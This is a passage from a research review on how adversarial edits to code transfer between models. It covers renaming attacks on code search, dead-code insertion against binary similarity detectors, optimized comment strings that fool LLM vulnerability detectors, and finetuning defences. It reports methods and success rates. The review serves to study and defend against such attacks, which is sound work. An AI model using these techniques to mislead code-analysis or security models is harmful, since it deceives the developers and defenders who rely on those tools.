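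Wang and colleagues also used two of the target models, OASIS and Nomic-embed-code, to set α. They tried four values on 1,000 pairs and chose 0.1 because it gave the largest gains on both of these models and on CodeT5+. They did not use Voyage-code-3 to choose α. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the gain from 33.95 to 39.83 on CodeT5+ and from 28.78 to 42.39 on Nomic-embed-code. An attacker without access to any target might have chosen 0.05, which was almost as good on CodeT5+ and gave 40.06 on Nomic-embed-code, so using 0.1 instead made little difference.

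On the language models, the gradient accounted for 6 to 7 of the roughly 17 points lost, a larger share than on Nomic-embed-code. The style constraint mattered most. Without it, similarity gains on the embedding models rose slightly, but the language models recovered most of their accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that names like `getToElasticsearchgpu` are too incoherent to mislead a language model. A high similarity gain on an embedding model is thus a poor predictor of whether an edit will fool a language model.

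### Comparison with DAMP and CodeAttack

Wang and colleagues adapted two older attacks, DAMP and CodeAttack, to code search and compared them with their own on 1,000 CoSQA pairs. DAMP, run directly on OASIS, gained 10.45 points and took 81 minutes of computing time. Their own attack, which renamed programs on CodeT5+, gained 18.66 points on OASIS and took 47 minutes. CodeAttack, run directly on Voyage-code-3, gained 5.18 points after about 10.8 million queries. Their own attack gained 28.03 points on the same model with 1,000 queries, one per program.

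The comparison favours an attack designed for search. CodeAttack takes its candidate words from CodeBERT, and they may be unrelated to the query. Neither older attack has a bonus for query words, the part of the new attack that transfers best.

Both older attacks nevertheless transferred. DAMP's programs gained 10.5 points on OASIS, where the search ran, and 10.8 on CodeT5+, 16.2 on Nomic-embed-code and 12.7 on Voyage-code-3. CodeAttack's gained 5.2 on Voyage-code-3 and 5.6 to 8.8 on the other three. DAMP had shown no significant transfer between two graph networks that fill in missing variables, so the task seems to matter a lot. In code search, every model compares the program with the same query, and a name that brings the program closer to the query on one model is likely to do so on another. The measure probably matters too, because a gain of a few points counts as transfer here, while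 an attack on the graph networks had to change their answer.

### Finetuning as a defence

Wang and colleagues tried to defend CodeT5+ by finetuning it with attacked programs as examples of wrong answers. They trained one version only on these examples and another on both these and ordinary CoSQA data. They then measured search quality and the gains from three attacks, which used names chosen on the original CodeT5+, on OASIS, and on the finetuned model itself.

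| CodeT5+ version | MRR | Gain, original CodeT5+ names | Gain, OASIS names | Gain, names from finetuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 72.4 | 39.90 | 22.25 | |
| Attacked examples only | 34.1 | −22.70 | −15.70 | 7.14 |
| Mixed with ordinary data | 72.3 | 4.00 | 4.42 | 34.70 |

Training only on attacked examples made the model hard to fool but halved the quality of its search results. The gains were negative because the renamed programs ended up further from the query than the originals. The model may have learned to recognize this kind of renaming and move such programs away from the query, which would not require a better understanding of the code.

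The mixed version kept its search quality and resisted both sets of names from other models. An attacker with access to its weights could still choose new names that gained 34.70 points. These names also worked on other models, gaining 29.93 points on Nomic-embed-code, 22.61 on Voyage-code-3 and 15.54 on OASIS. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial finetuning is not a sufficient defence.

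Their conclusion applies to open models, whose weights an attacker can download. The results are more encouraging for a company that keeps its model closed, since pure transfer gained only about 4 points on the mixed version. This protection may not last, because the training examples and the test attacks came from the same method, and an attacker could finetune a surrogate in the same way before choosing names. Wang and colleagues did not test an attack from one finetuned model on another.

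### The unexplained cause

Wang and colleagues write that the causes of the transfer "remain unclear". They suggest that the models may have overlapping pretraining data, but too few developers publish enough detail to check. The target models also differ from CodeT5+ in size and tokenizer, while OASIS, Nomic-embed-code and Voyage-code-3 use nearly the same tokenizer, so the experiment cannot isolate any single cause. Overlapping data may not be necessary for much of the effect, because any model trained to match descriptions with code could learn to favour programs whose names repeat the words of the query, whichever repositories it was trained on.

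## How shared pretraining and architecture affect transfer

Two code models can share an architecture, pretraining data, tokenizer, task or fine-tuning data, and each of these could help an adversarial program transfer between them. Published experiments rarely separate these causes because researchers mostly test existing models, which differ in several ways at once.

The table shows one or two results from each main experiment. "New errors" means the share of programs that the target model got right before the edit and wrong after it.

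| Surrogate | Target | Task | What the pair shares | Measure | Result | Random-edit control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-FiLM | GGNN | Choosing a variable | Task, training data | Not stated | No significant transfer | None |
| Random forest | Random forest | Authorship | Task, features, learning method | Share of programs fooling the surrogate that also fool the target | 79% | None |
| LSTM | Transformer | Java comments | Task, training data | BLEU lost | 57% | 39% |
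| GraphCodeBERT | CodeBERT and CodeT5 | Average of four tasks | Tasks, training data, similar pretraining | New errors (approximate) | 18% | Not matched |
| UniXcoder | Code Llama 7B | Defects for one, equivalence for the other | Neither task nor design | Equivalent pairs missed | 64.56% | None |
| Seq2seq | GPT-4 | Naming a function | Task | New errors | 21.04% | None |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Vulnerabilities, string in a comment | Task, model family | New errors | 91.53% | 13.2% |
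| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | GPT-4o | Vulnerabilities, string in a comment | Task | New errors | 65.48% | None |
| CodeT5+ | Voyage-code-3 | Code search | Task | Similarity gained | 27.13 points | None |
| Gemini | GMN | Matching compiled functions | Task, input features, graph design | Weighted score out of 250 | 96 | None |

### Which results can be compared

Even the four rows based on new errors can't be ranked, because the edits range from renamed variables to an optimized string in a comment, and the tasks differ in how much any edit hurts performance. GraphCodeBERT's 34% and the random forests' 79% use the same measure, but the attack on the forests rewrote much more of each program.

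Only two rows, those for the Transformer comment generator and the larger Qwen model, have a random-edit control of the same form.

Transfer rates are safer to compare within one experiment, especially when only the surrogate changes. A fragile target then raises every rate, so the differences between the rates come from the surrogates. If the target changes instead, a high rate may only mean that the target is easy to fool.

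### Architecture

The best test of how architecture affects transfer comes from models that read compiled programs instead of source code. These models estimate how similarly two binary functions behave, which helps analysts find known vulnerabilities in software without its source. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attacked four such models and tested the edited functions from each attack on the other three.

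Two of the models, jTrans and SAFE, represent a function as a sequence of instructions. The other two, Gemini (unrelated to Google's models) and GMN, represent it as a graph of basic blocks, which are stretches of code without branches. The attack inserts dead branches, splits blocks, reorders instructions and swaps instructions for equivalent ones. It is meant to make a function look like an unrelated function that exists in four compiled versions.

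The score in the matrix depends on how many of those four versions rank among the ten functions most similar to the edited one, out of a pool of 128. If *A*₁ is the percentage of attempts that bring at least one version into the top ten, *A*₂ at least two, and so on, the score is

0.25 · *A*₁ + 0.5 · *A*₂ + 0.75 · *A*₃ + *A*₄

Chen and colleagues present it as a percentage, but its maximum is 250. The last row is calculated from their results for unedited functions. It uses the top five because they do not report starting rates for the top ten.

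| Surrogate | On jTrans | On SAFE | On Gemini | On GMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jTrans (sequence) | | 59.50 | 39.75 | 42.50 |
| SAFE (sequence) | 40.75 | | 41.00 | 44.00 |
| Gemini (graph) | 31.00 | 32.75 | | 96.00 |
| GMN (graph) | 30.45 | 36.00 | 65.50 | |
| No edits, top five only | 16.25 | 24.00 | 26.50 | 32.00 |

For every target in the table, the best surrogate is the one that takes programs as input in the same form as the target. Its lead over the next best surrogate is about 10 points on jTrans, 24 on SAFE, 25 on Gemini and 52 on GMN. An older attack that Chen and colleagues used as a baseline gave scores within 5 points of those in the table for every surrogate-target pair, so the choice of models mattered far more than the choice of attack.

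Transfer between sequence models and graph models may be close to zero. Unedited functions already score 32 on GMN when only the top five count, and counting the top ten can only raise that. Functions edited against jTrans and SAFE scored 42.50 and 44.00 on GMN with the top ten counted, which may therefore be little better than no attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that graph models are harder to mislead with functions made for other models, but the raw scores do not show this. Functions made for the sequence models scored 39.75 to 44.00 on the graph models, and functions made for the graph models scored 30.45 to 36.00 on the sequence models.

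"Architecture" here also covers both the design of the network and the form of its input. SAFE is a recurrent network and jTrans is a pretrained transformer, so their designs share little beyond reading instructions in order. The two graph models, Gemini and GMN, have more in common. Gemini describes each block by eight numbers, such as its count of arithmetic instructions. GMN accepts any description, and Chen and colleagues gave it the same eight numbers. An edit that changes those numbers therefore changes the input of both models in the same way, which may explain much of the 96. Repeating the test with different features for GMN would show how much.

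Yefet and colleagues found no significant transfer between graph networks that choose variables in C#, which also suggests that a broadly similar design is not enough. The sample of 100 compiled functions came from only 25 functions, each compiled in four ways, so gaps of a few points mean little.

### HABITAT's measurements

Li and Tang tried to explain transfer by measuring several internal properties of CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder and Code Llama, mostly on 100 files from the authorship dataset. They then judged which properties drive transfer.

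For most pairs of models, the rankings of important positions had a correlation below 0.1, and Li and Tang conclude that position is not a dominant cause of transfer. The conclusion is reasonable, but two copies of CodeBERT that started from different random weights might also agree poorly. Without that comparison, a correlation this low could mean either that the models are unrelated or that the measurement is noisy.

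They consider the kind of insertion a dominant cause, because dead branches and dead loops, which never run, appeared among the successful edits on all the encoders. However, the proportions varied widely. Dead loops made up more than half of the successful edits on UniXcoder. On CodeT5, dead branches made up 34.6% and uncalled functions 38.3%, leaving 27.1% for the other four kinds combined, including dead loops.

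These figures are also shares of successes, not success rates. HABITAT's search returns to whatever worked early, so a kind of insertion can have a large share because the search tried it often. Length may matter too, since a dead branch or loop adds more text than a comment or print statement. Success rates per attempt, for insertions of equal length, would be better evidence.

Li and Tang measured how much of each model's attention, the weight it gives to other tokens when processing one, falls on tokens at most five places away. The share was 48.4% for Code Llama, 32.5% for CodeBERT and 2.7% for CodeT5. They call these differences a direct explanation for the models' different weaknesses, but results from only three models would fit many explanations. The comparison is also uneven, because a token in Code Llama can attend only to earlier tokens, while a token in CodeBERT can attend to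 the whole program.

#### Distances between models

The last measurement is the distance between the vectors that two models produce for the same program. On average it was 3.559 between CodeT5 and Code Llama, 21.945 between CodeBERT and CodeT5, and 21.846 between CodeBERT and Code Llama. Li and Tang take the small distance between CodeT5 and Code Llama as a sign that the two have similar feature spaces, and use this to explain why adversarial programs transfer between them. However, CodeT5 is the model least like Code Llama by the attention measure.

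The distances cannot support the explanation, because numbers at the same position in two models' vectors have no common meaning. Li and Tang compute each distance by subtracting one vector from the other position by position, ignoring the extra numbers in the longer vector. Code Llama 7B produces 4,096 numbers per token and CodeBERT 768, so this discards more than four fifths of Code Llama's vector.

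Training does not make the first number in one model's representation correspond to the first number in another's. Suppose two models have learned the same two features, how much a program loops and how much it prints, but store them in opposite orders. For a program that loops heavily and prints nothing, one model produces (3, 0) and the other (0, 3). The distance between these vectors is about 4.2, although they represent the same feature values.

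The same holds for any rotation of the vectors. If *R* is a rotation and *w* holds the weights of the classifier on top of the encoder, then

(*Rw*) · (*R E(x)*) = *w* · *E(x)*

so a model with rotated vectors and rotated weights gives the same answer to every program. Training could end at either version. A rotation does not change distances inside one model, which is why HABITAT can sensibly measure how far an edit moves a program within a single encoder. Distances from one model to another change with every rotation.

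Li and Tang's figures probably reflect the lengths of the vectors. They also measured the cosine similarity between models, and the averages were 0.051 for the most similar pair and at most 0.002 for the others. The vectors were therefore almost at right angles, and the distance between two vectors at right angles depends only on their lengths *a* and *b*:

√(*a*² + *b*²)

Vector lengths of 21.8 for CodeBERT, 2.9 for CodeT5 and 2.0 for Code Llama would reproduce all three distances to within 0.1. CodeBERT would then be far from the others only because its vectors are longer, and dividing them by ten would bring it close without changing the information they carry about code.

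The distances also fail as a prediction. If closeness to Code Llama produced transfer, CodeT5 should be the best surrogate against it. It was on authorship, but on defect detection UniXcoder gave the highest rate and CodeT5 the lowest. (Those rates are a poor test of transfer in any case.)

A sound comparison of two models would use only relations within each model. For each program in a set, one could rank the others by similarity under each model, then check how well the two rankings agree. Rotating a model's vectors would not change its rankings. Ten models would give 45 pairs, enough to see whether adversarial programs transfer more often between models whose rankings agree more.

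### Tokenizer and pretraining data

A study of ordinary text suggests that the tokenizer could greatly affect transfer. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained 63 classifiers to sort news stories by topic or film reviews by opinion, and attacked them by replacing words with synonyms. They first measured transfer between two copies of the same model that differed only in random starting weights. Then they changed one property of the surrogate at a time and recorded how far the transfer rate fell below that baseline.

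| Property changed | Fall on news, greedy attack | Fall on news, genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 points | 3.0 points |
| Architecture | 19.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Word vectors | 8.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Depth | 6.6 points | 1.3 points |

The ranking was the same on film reviews. The effect sizes depended heavily on the attack, so they are less reliable than the ranking.

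Yuan and colleagues compared models that read single characters, pieces of words or whole words. Nearly all code models read pieces of words and differ only in how they split them, so tokenization may affect transfer between them much less. The code-search experiment gives some evidence for this, because names chosen on CodeT5+, which has a vocabulary of 32,103 tokens, transferred to OASIS, Voyage-code-3 and Nomic-embed-code. Wang and colleagues report that OASIS and Voyage-code-3 use the same tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, and that Nomic-embed-code's differs only in the number assigned to one special token.

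Names chosen on OASIS allow a closer test because two of the other models share its tokenizer and CodeT5+ does not. The table shows how much of the gap between irrelevant code and a correct answer those names closed on average, and how gains on OASIS correlated with gains on the target model.

| Target | OASIS's tokenizer? | Gap closed, Python | Correlation, Python | Gap closed, C++ | Correlation, C++ |
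|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | No | 69% | 0.76 | 47% | 0.69 |
| Nomic-embed-code | Nearly identical | 71% | 0.85 | 33% | 0.87 |
| Voyage-code-3 | Yes | 57% | 0.88 | 26% | 0.86 |

A shared tokenizer did not make the names more effective. They worked about as well on CodeT5+ as on Nomic-embed-code in Python, and better on CodeT5+ in C++. But gains on OASIS more accurately predicted gains on the two models that share its tokenizer, so an attacker could better choose which programs to submit to them.

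The tokenizer may not be the reason for that. Developers who fine-tune an existing model usually keep its tokenizer, so the overlap could mean that the three models descend from related ones and saw much of the same code in pretraining. Wang and colleagues could not check this because most of the training data are undisclosed.

Pretraining itself seems to protect text models against transferred attacks. In Yuan and colleagues' news experiment, adversarial examples made on one LSTM fooled other LSTMs 44.8% of the time, but fooled BERT-family models, which were pretrained on large amounts of text, only 19.0% of the time. Examples made on BERT-family models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. BERT models also differ from LSTMs in architecture and tokenizer, so pretraining is only one possible cause of the asymmetry.

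None of the code experiments in the first table varied only the pretraining data. The closest evidence is that CodeAttack did similar damage to CodeBERT and to RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ordinary text, but that experiment did not measure transfer.

### Task and fine-tuning data

Papernot and colleagues attacked an image classifier using a surrogate trained on the classifier's outputs. *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar attack on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The researchers collected the model's answers to coding questions and fine-tuned CodeT5 and CodeBERT on them. They then used one of these imitation models to find the most important tokens in a program, changed the code there without altering the program's behavior, and asked text-davinci-003 to summarize the result.

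The researchers tested up to 90 edited programs from the imitation attack and from each of three older attacks, submitting every program three times. The imitation attack misled the model all three times with 9.5% of its programs, compared with 1.11% for CodeAttack and 0% for the other two. A further 4.78% of the imitation attack's programs misled the model only once or twice, so a single query per program would have overstated the attack's reliability.

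The 9.5% amounts to eight or nine programs, and the comparison does not show that imitation was the cause. A fairer baseline would be the same attack using a CodeT5 fine-tuned on ordinary data. Some edits may also change a program's behaviour. In the paper's example, the attack replaced `x` with `x*x/x` in a function that checks whether a number is a palindrome, and the new expression fails when `x` is zero.

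Transfer between the authorship forests was high, although they shared no training files. They did share the same authors and the same list of features. Gemini and GMN also shared a list of features.

### Model size

Sun and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder models of different sizes as surrogates to choose variable names, then tested those names on the 32-billion-parameter version.

| Model used to choose the names | Success on the 32-billion model |
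|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 6% to 7% |
| 14 billion parameters | 26.94% |
| The 32-billion model itself | 92.60% |

The target and kind of edit stayed the same, so the rise of about 20 points from the smallest surrogates to the 14-billion-parameter one reflects the surrogates. Sun and colleagues propose a minimum capacity for surrogates, but three sizes are too few to locate one. Chance may also account for some of the rise, since success rates had standard deviations of 7 to 11 points when they repeated direct attacks on three other models, optimizing on different functions.

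Random names fooled the models in this study 7% to 30% of the time, so the small surrogates may have contributed nothing. Even the 14-billion-parameter surrogate's rate falls within that range.

Targets from the same family as the source model were not reliably easier to fool. The 14-billion model's strings fooled the larger Qwen model more often than any other target only when they were placed in comments. Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable than the larger Qwen model to renamed variables and both kinds of preprocessor text, and CodeAstra was more vulnerable to dead branches.

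Some surrogates also work better because the search is more effective on them. Sun and colleagues optimized strings placed in comments, which fooled Llama 3.1 8B 64.50% of the time when optimized on Qwen but 42.01% when optimized on Llama itself. For strings in the names of unused macros, the rates were 96.33% with Qwen and 65.46% with Llama. Sun and colleagues suggest that training across several models finds more transferable weaknesses, but their transferred strings came from a single Qwen model. It seems more likely that the search got stuck on Llama. Strings from a larger or more closely related surrogate could therefore transfer less well than strings from a worse match that is easier to search.

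### The random start

Two models can share everything on the list above and still differ, because training begins from random weights. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) measured the effect on image classifiers by training one surrogate and 100 targets with the same architecture, training method and data. The average adversarial image fooled only 8% of the targets on handwritten digits, and 36% on small colour photographs with a larger network. These rates are low partly because the attack produces images very close to the surrogate's decision boundary.

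Adversarial versions of some images fooled most targets, while those of many others fooled almost none. Katzir and Elovici then repeated the photograph experiment with a second surrogate that differed from the first only in its random start, and compared the two surrogates' results for matching attacks. The outcomes agreed 80% of the time, but mostly because both attacks failed. Among the images that fooled at least one target, agreement was 27%, or 14% when the target also had to give the same wrong answer as the surrogate.

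They conclude that nobody can reliably predict whether a particular example will transfer, and that an attacker who cannot tolerate failure would avoid the method. Prediction seems easier in code search, where the gain on CodeT5+ correlated with the gain on other models at about 0.6. Still, a published transfer rate from a single trained surrogate might have been noticeably different if the surrogate had been trained from another random start.

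Katzir and Elovici also tested the digit images on 100 random forests, whose architecture is unrelated to the surrogate's. The attack succeeded 74% of the time on the forests, compared with 8% on targets with the same architecture as the surrogate. A target's fragility can therefore matter far more than its similarity to the surrogate.

### A design that changes one cause at a time

Of the code experiments in the first table, only Sun and colleagues' varied a single factor, the size of the surrogate. Yuan and colleagues' method for text would also work for code if researchers trained the models themselves.

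They would begin with one recipe, for example an encoder with 100 million parameters, a fixed tokenizer, a fixed collection of code and a single task such as code classification. Training five copies from different random starts and attacking each one would show how well programs transfer when the models share everything else. Each variant would then change one part of the recipe:

- an encoder-decoder with the same number of parameters;
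- pretraining code from different repositories, in the same languages and amounts;
- a tokenizer that cuts names differently;
- different fine-tuning examples for the same task;
- a quarter or four times as many parameters.

Each variant would also need several random starts. The researchers would search on every variant and submit the edited programs, once each, to the same five original copies. Random edits of the same kind would provide the control. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

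| Source of the edits | New errors on the original copies | Loss from the change |
|---|---|---|
| Another original copy | 40% | |
| Different tokenizer | 37% | 3 points |
| Different pretraining code | 30% | 10 points |
| Different architecture | 22% | 18 points |
| Random edits | 15% | |

Every row uses the same targets, so subtracting one row from another cancels out the targets' fragility. In the control, a surrogate with a different architecture would still add 7 points to the error rate from random edits, compared with 25 points for another original copy.

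Real models usually differ in several ways, so some variants should change two things at once. If the effects added up, a surrogate with a different tokenizer and different pretraining code would lose 13 points and produce 27% new errors. A much lower transfer rate would mean that each difference reduces transfer more when the other is present, and that testing one change at a time underestimates the gap between unrelated models.

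A surrogate variant may give poor transfer results only because the attack found few adversarial programs on it. Reporting the attack's success rate on the surrogate, and the transfer rate among the programs that fooled it, would show whether this happened. Running the attack in both directions would also help, since transfer from GMN to Gemini was much weaker than from Gemini to GMN.

Five original copies and three copies of each of the six variants require 23 pretraining runs, which is affordable at this size but not for models with billions of parameters. For larger models, researchers could use model families that developers release in several sizes, as Sun and colleagues did. The developers would need to confirm that they trained every size on the same data, because otherwise researchers couldn't separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

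## Whether transfer shows shared non-robust features

When names chosen on one code model mislead another more often than random names do, both models may rely on the same non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed the theory behind this idea to explain adversarial images, and it also explains why they transfer. The theory means something different when applied to code, and several other explanations also fit the transfer results there.

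### Useful and robustly useful features

Suppose a classifier has to choose between two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ *y* · *f(x)* ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every input:

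E[ min over δ of *y* · *f(x + δ)* ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

For images, the permitted changes are usually limited to a small shift in each pixel. A non-robust feature correlates with the label, but the permitted changes can break that correlation. Ordinary training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, because a classifier can lower its loss with any feature that correlates with the label.

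Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in four steps.

1. They trained a standard classifier on ordinary photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a class *t* and altered the pixels slightly until the classifier answered *t*.
3. They labelled the altered photograph *t*, although a person would still see the original class.
4. They trained a new classifier on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

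If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful. The table shows its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random class *t* | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, *t* fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

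CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The last row is more surprising because all training photographs of one class received the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on what people see would therefore have got nearly every test photograph wrong.

The theory predicts transfer because the useful patterns are in the data, so two classifiers that learn from similar photographs will probably pick up many of the same ones. An alteration that reverses those patterns affects both classifiers. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label photographs that they had made with one network, a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these photographs.

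### Objections from image research

The relabelling result has other possible explanations. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images that all had wrong labels, and the model still generalized to the original test set. Some of the accuracy could therefore come from learning from another model's errors. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features in the altered images could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

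*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial images exploit no useful feature. The attack searched for alterations that fool one classifier while ten other copies still answer correctly. The resulting images fooled the attacked classifier 98.6% of the time but a newly trained copy only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. A classifier trained on them with fixed wrong labels got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial images come from useful features. They added that a new classifier learned nothing from the images that did not transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

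In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often adversarial images exploit features that models share and how often they exploit quirks of one model. They replicated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for fixed ones. They then attacked a classifier and measured how far the outputs of four retrained copies moved. When the attack could shift each pixel by 3 of 255 brightness levels, 39.6% of the successful images moved the copies less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would. At 8 levels, only 0.2% did. Small attacks therefore often exploit quirks of one model, while larger ones mostly exploit shared features. An edit to code is always a large step, which might favour shared features, but a search that stops at its first success can still find an edit that exploits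 a quirk of one model.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise another objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, concluding that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They trained models on photographs that contained only non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that need no labels, and compared each result with the same method's result on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio to the ordinary result was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Words in the names used in code would do better on this test, because models learn to use them in quite different kinds of training, such as writing comments, naming functions and matching code to queries.

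### The hypothesis for code

To restate the definition for code, replace the altered image *x + δ* with any program *x′* that permitted edits can produce from *x*:

E[ min over *x′* of *y* · *f(x′)* ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and Wang (2020) describe an attacker who can apply a sequence of semantics-preserving transformations. Code researchers also took up the concept of non-robust features early. According to *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation* (2022), the paper that introduced the renaming attack MHM defined robust and non-robust features of neural networks.

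As an example, take the task of deciding whether a function sorts its input (*y* = +1) or not (*y* = −1), and suppose that half of all functions do. Let *f* be +1 if some variable or helper function has "sort" in its name, and −1 otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of sorting functions contain such a name and 2% of the others do. For sorting functions, *y* · *f* averages 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and for the others it averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. The overall average is 0.58, so the feature is useful. (Rescaling *f* as the definition requires would raise this to about 0.63.)

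An attacker can rename `sorted_items` to `items_out` in a sorting function, and `total` to `sort_total` in any other function. The product *y* · *f* is then −1 for every program, so the feature is non-robust. The unused variable `introsorter`, which made code2vec predict `sort` for two different methods, probably worked the same way.

The hypothesis makes a substantive claim only for a fixed list of modest edits, such as renaming and inserting dead code. If an attacker could make any semantics-preserving edit, they could replace a program with any other that computes the same thing, using different loops, operators and library calls. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts, or any other nontrivial fact about what it computes. Nearly every feature that a model can calculate would then count as non-robust, and the hypothesis would be almost trivially true.

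The right list also depends on the task. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies, mentions tests of type inference that change the integers in a program. This alters what the program does, but the variable is still an integer, so the correct answer stays the same. In authorship attribution, by contrast, rewriting a file in another programmer's style preserves its behaviour but changes the style that the label depends on, so it is less clear that the classifier is making a mistake.

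Non-robust image features are invisible to people because the permitted changes are invisible. Code can also have non-robust features that people can see, such as the word "sort", which renaming can remove but any programmer can read.

### Other explanations for transfer

Li and Tang make a version of the argument that transfer shows shared features. They write that pretraining on large collections of code teaches different models the same underlying properties of programs, and that this is why adversarial programs transfer. Shared features would produce transfer, but other things would too.

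Some edits hurt any model, and random-edit controls measure how much. Random renaming did about two thirds as much damage to the Transformer comment generator as names chosen using an LSTM did. Subtracting the control correctly measures what a surrogate contributes, but it can hide evidence that models share non-robust features. Random renaming does damage partly by removing helpful names, which are non-robust features in the formal sense, so two models that both lose accuracy under it may well share a reliance on names. Random dead code, by contrast, leaves every helpful pattern in place and can only distract the model.

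Models may also err because of distribution shift, meaning that an edited program looks unlike anything in their training data, whatever the new names mean. If that were the main cause, nonsense names should hurt at least as much as misleading ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an earlier study of CodeBERT-style models in which misleading names did more damage than random strings, because they pointed the models toward a wrong answer. Distribution shift also can't explain the code-search results, since unfamiliar names alone wouldn't move a program toward one particular query. DAMP's attacks failed to transfer between graph networks, which fits neither shared features nor a general weakness to odd names, and suggests that names like `scsqbhj` exploited quirks of a single network.

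Shared training data only partly competes with shared non-robust features as an explanation for transfer, because in the theory useful features come from the data. The important distinction is between patterns that hold for code in general and accidents of particular files that both models saw, such as the duplicated Java methods in the comment-generation data. A model can also escape the weakness when most of its evidence comes from functions the attacker cannot edit, as the retrieval model Rencos does.

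Models may also agree simply because they solve the same task. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that the decision boundaries of different image models lie close together in arbitrary directions, not only in adversarial ones. If the same is true of code models, almost any edit that pushes a program over one model's boundary has a fair chance of pushing it over another's. However, they also describe cases in which adversarial examples do not transfer, so good performance on the same task does not guarantee transfer.

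### Names that would mislead a person

In Wang and colleagues' code-search attack, names chosen for their closeness to the query, without using gradients, kept 90% of the gain on Nomic-embed-code. Much of that transfer therefore came from words whose meaning a programmer would recognize. A developer skimming search results might also stop at a function whose variables are called `reference`, `content` and `output`. If so, the models share the weakness with people because of the ordinary meaning of the words.

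*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) raises the same possibility for images, suggesting that adversarial images that transfer between models may contain real information about the wrong class, and so come closer to fooling people.

There is a good case for using names, which are often the only evidence of what a program is for. A loop that adds up numbers could be totalling rainfall or revenue, and only the names show which. In the invented example, 60% of sorting functions and 2% of the others contain the word "sort", so finding it makes the odds that a function sorts 30 times higher. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) replaced all identifiers with placeholders in a function-naming task. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by 13.26% for Java and 30.18% for Python.

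A program's code determines its behaviour, however, and names are only indirect evidence of it. If a variable called `largest` holds a sum, a careful reader relies on the additions, not the name. Names are also unreliable evidence when the author wants to mislead, as when a vulnerability detector examines an attacker's code. Stronger models can still be misled. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in 2026, kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed readable code from scrambled code.

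Whether transfer shows shared non-robust features depends on the task. When a model writes comments or searches code, relying on names is mostly reasonable, and the flaw is giving them too much weight when the code contradicts them. When a model predicts a function's output or looks for a vulnerability, consistent renaming does not change the correct answer, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. Transfer on these last two tasks would be better evidence of a shared flaw.

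### Fooling two models in the same way

Two models that respond to the same misleading feature should often give the same wrong answer, whereas general damage to the input should scatter their errors. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) compared the errors of image classifiers, counting only images that both models first classified correctly and whose altered versions fooled the source model. Most transferred errors were the same mistake on both models, but different mistakes also occurred between very similar models. For one targeted attack on one dataset, different mistakes made up around 20% of cases even when the two networks had the same design and starting weights.

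Shared features can also explain why models make different mistakes on the same image. Waseda and colleagues altered images so that one model chose one wrong class and a second model chose another. They made two copies of this dataset, labelled one with the first model's wrong class and the other with the second's, and trained new classifiers on each. For simple pictures of clothing, the new classifiers were between 62.5% and 82.9% accurate on unaltered pictures with either set of labels. A single altered image can thus contain useful features of two wrong classes, and models that weight them differently will make different mistakes. The result was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where one new classifier was only 10.2% accurate, about the same as guessing.

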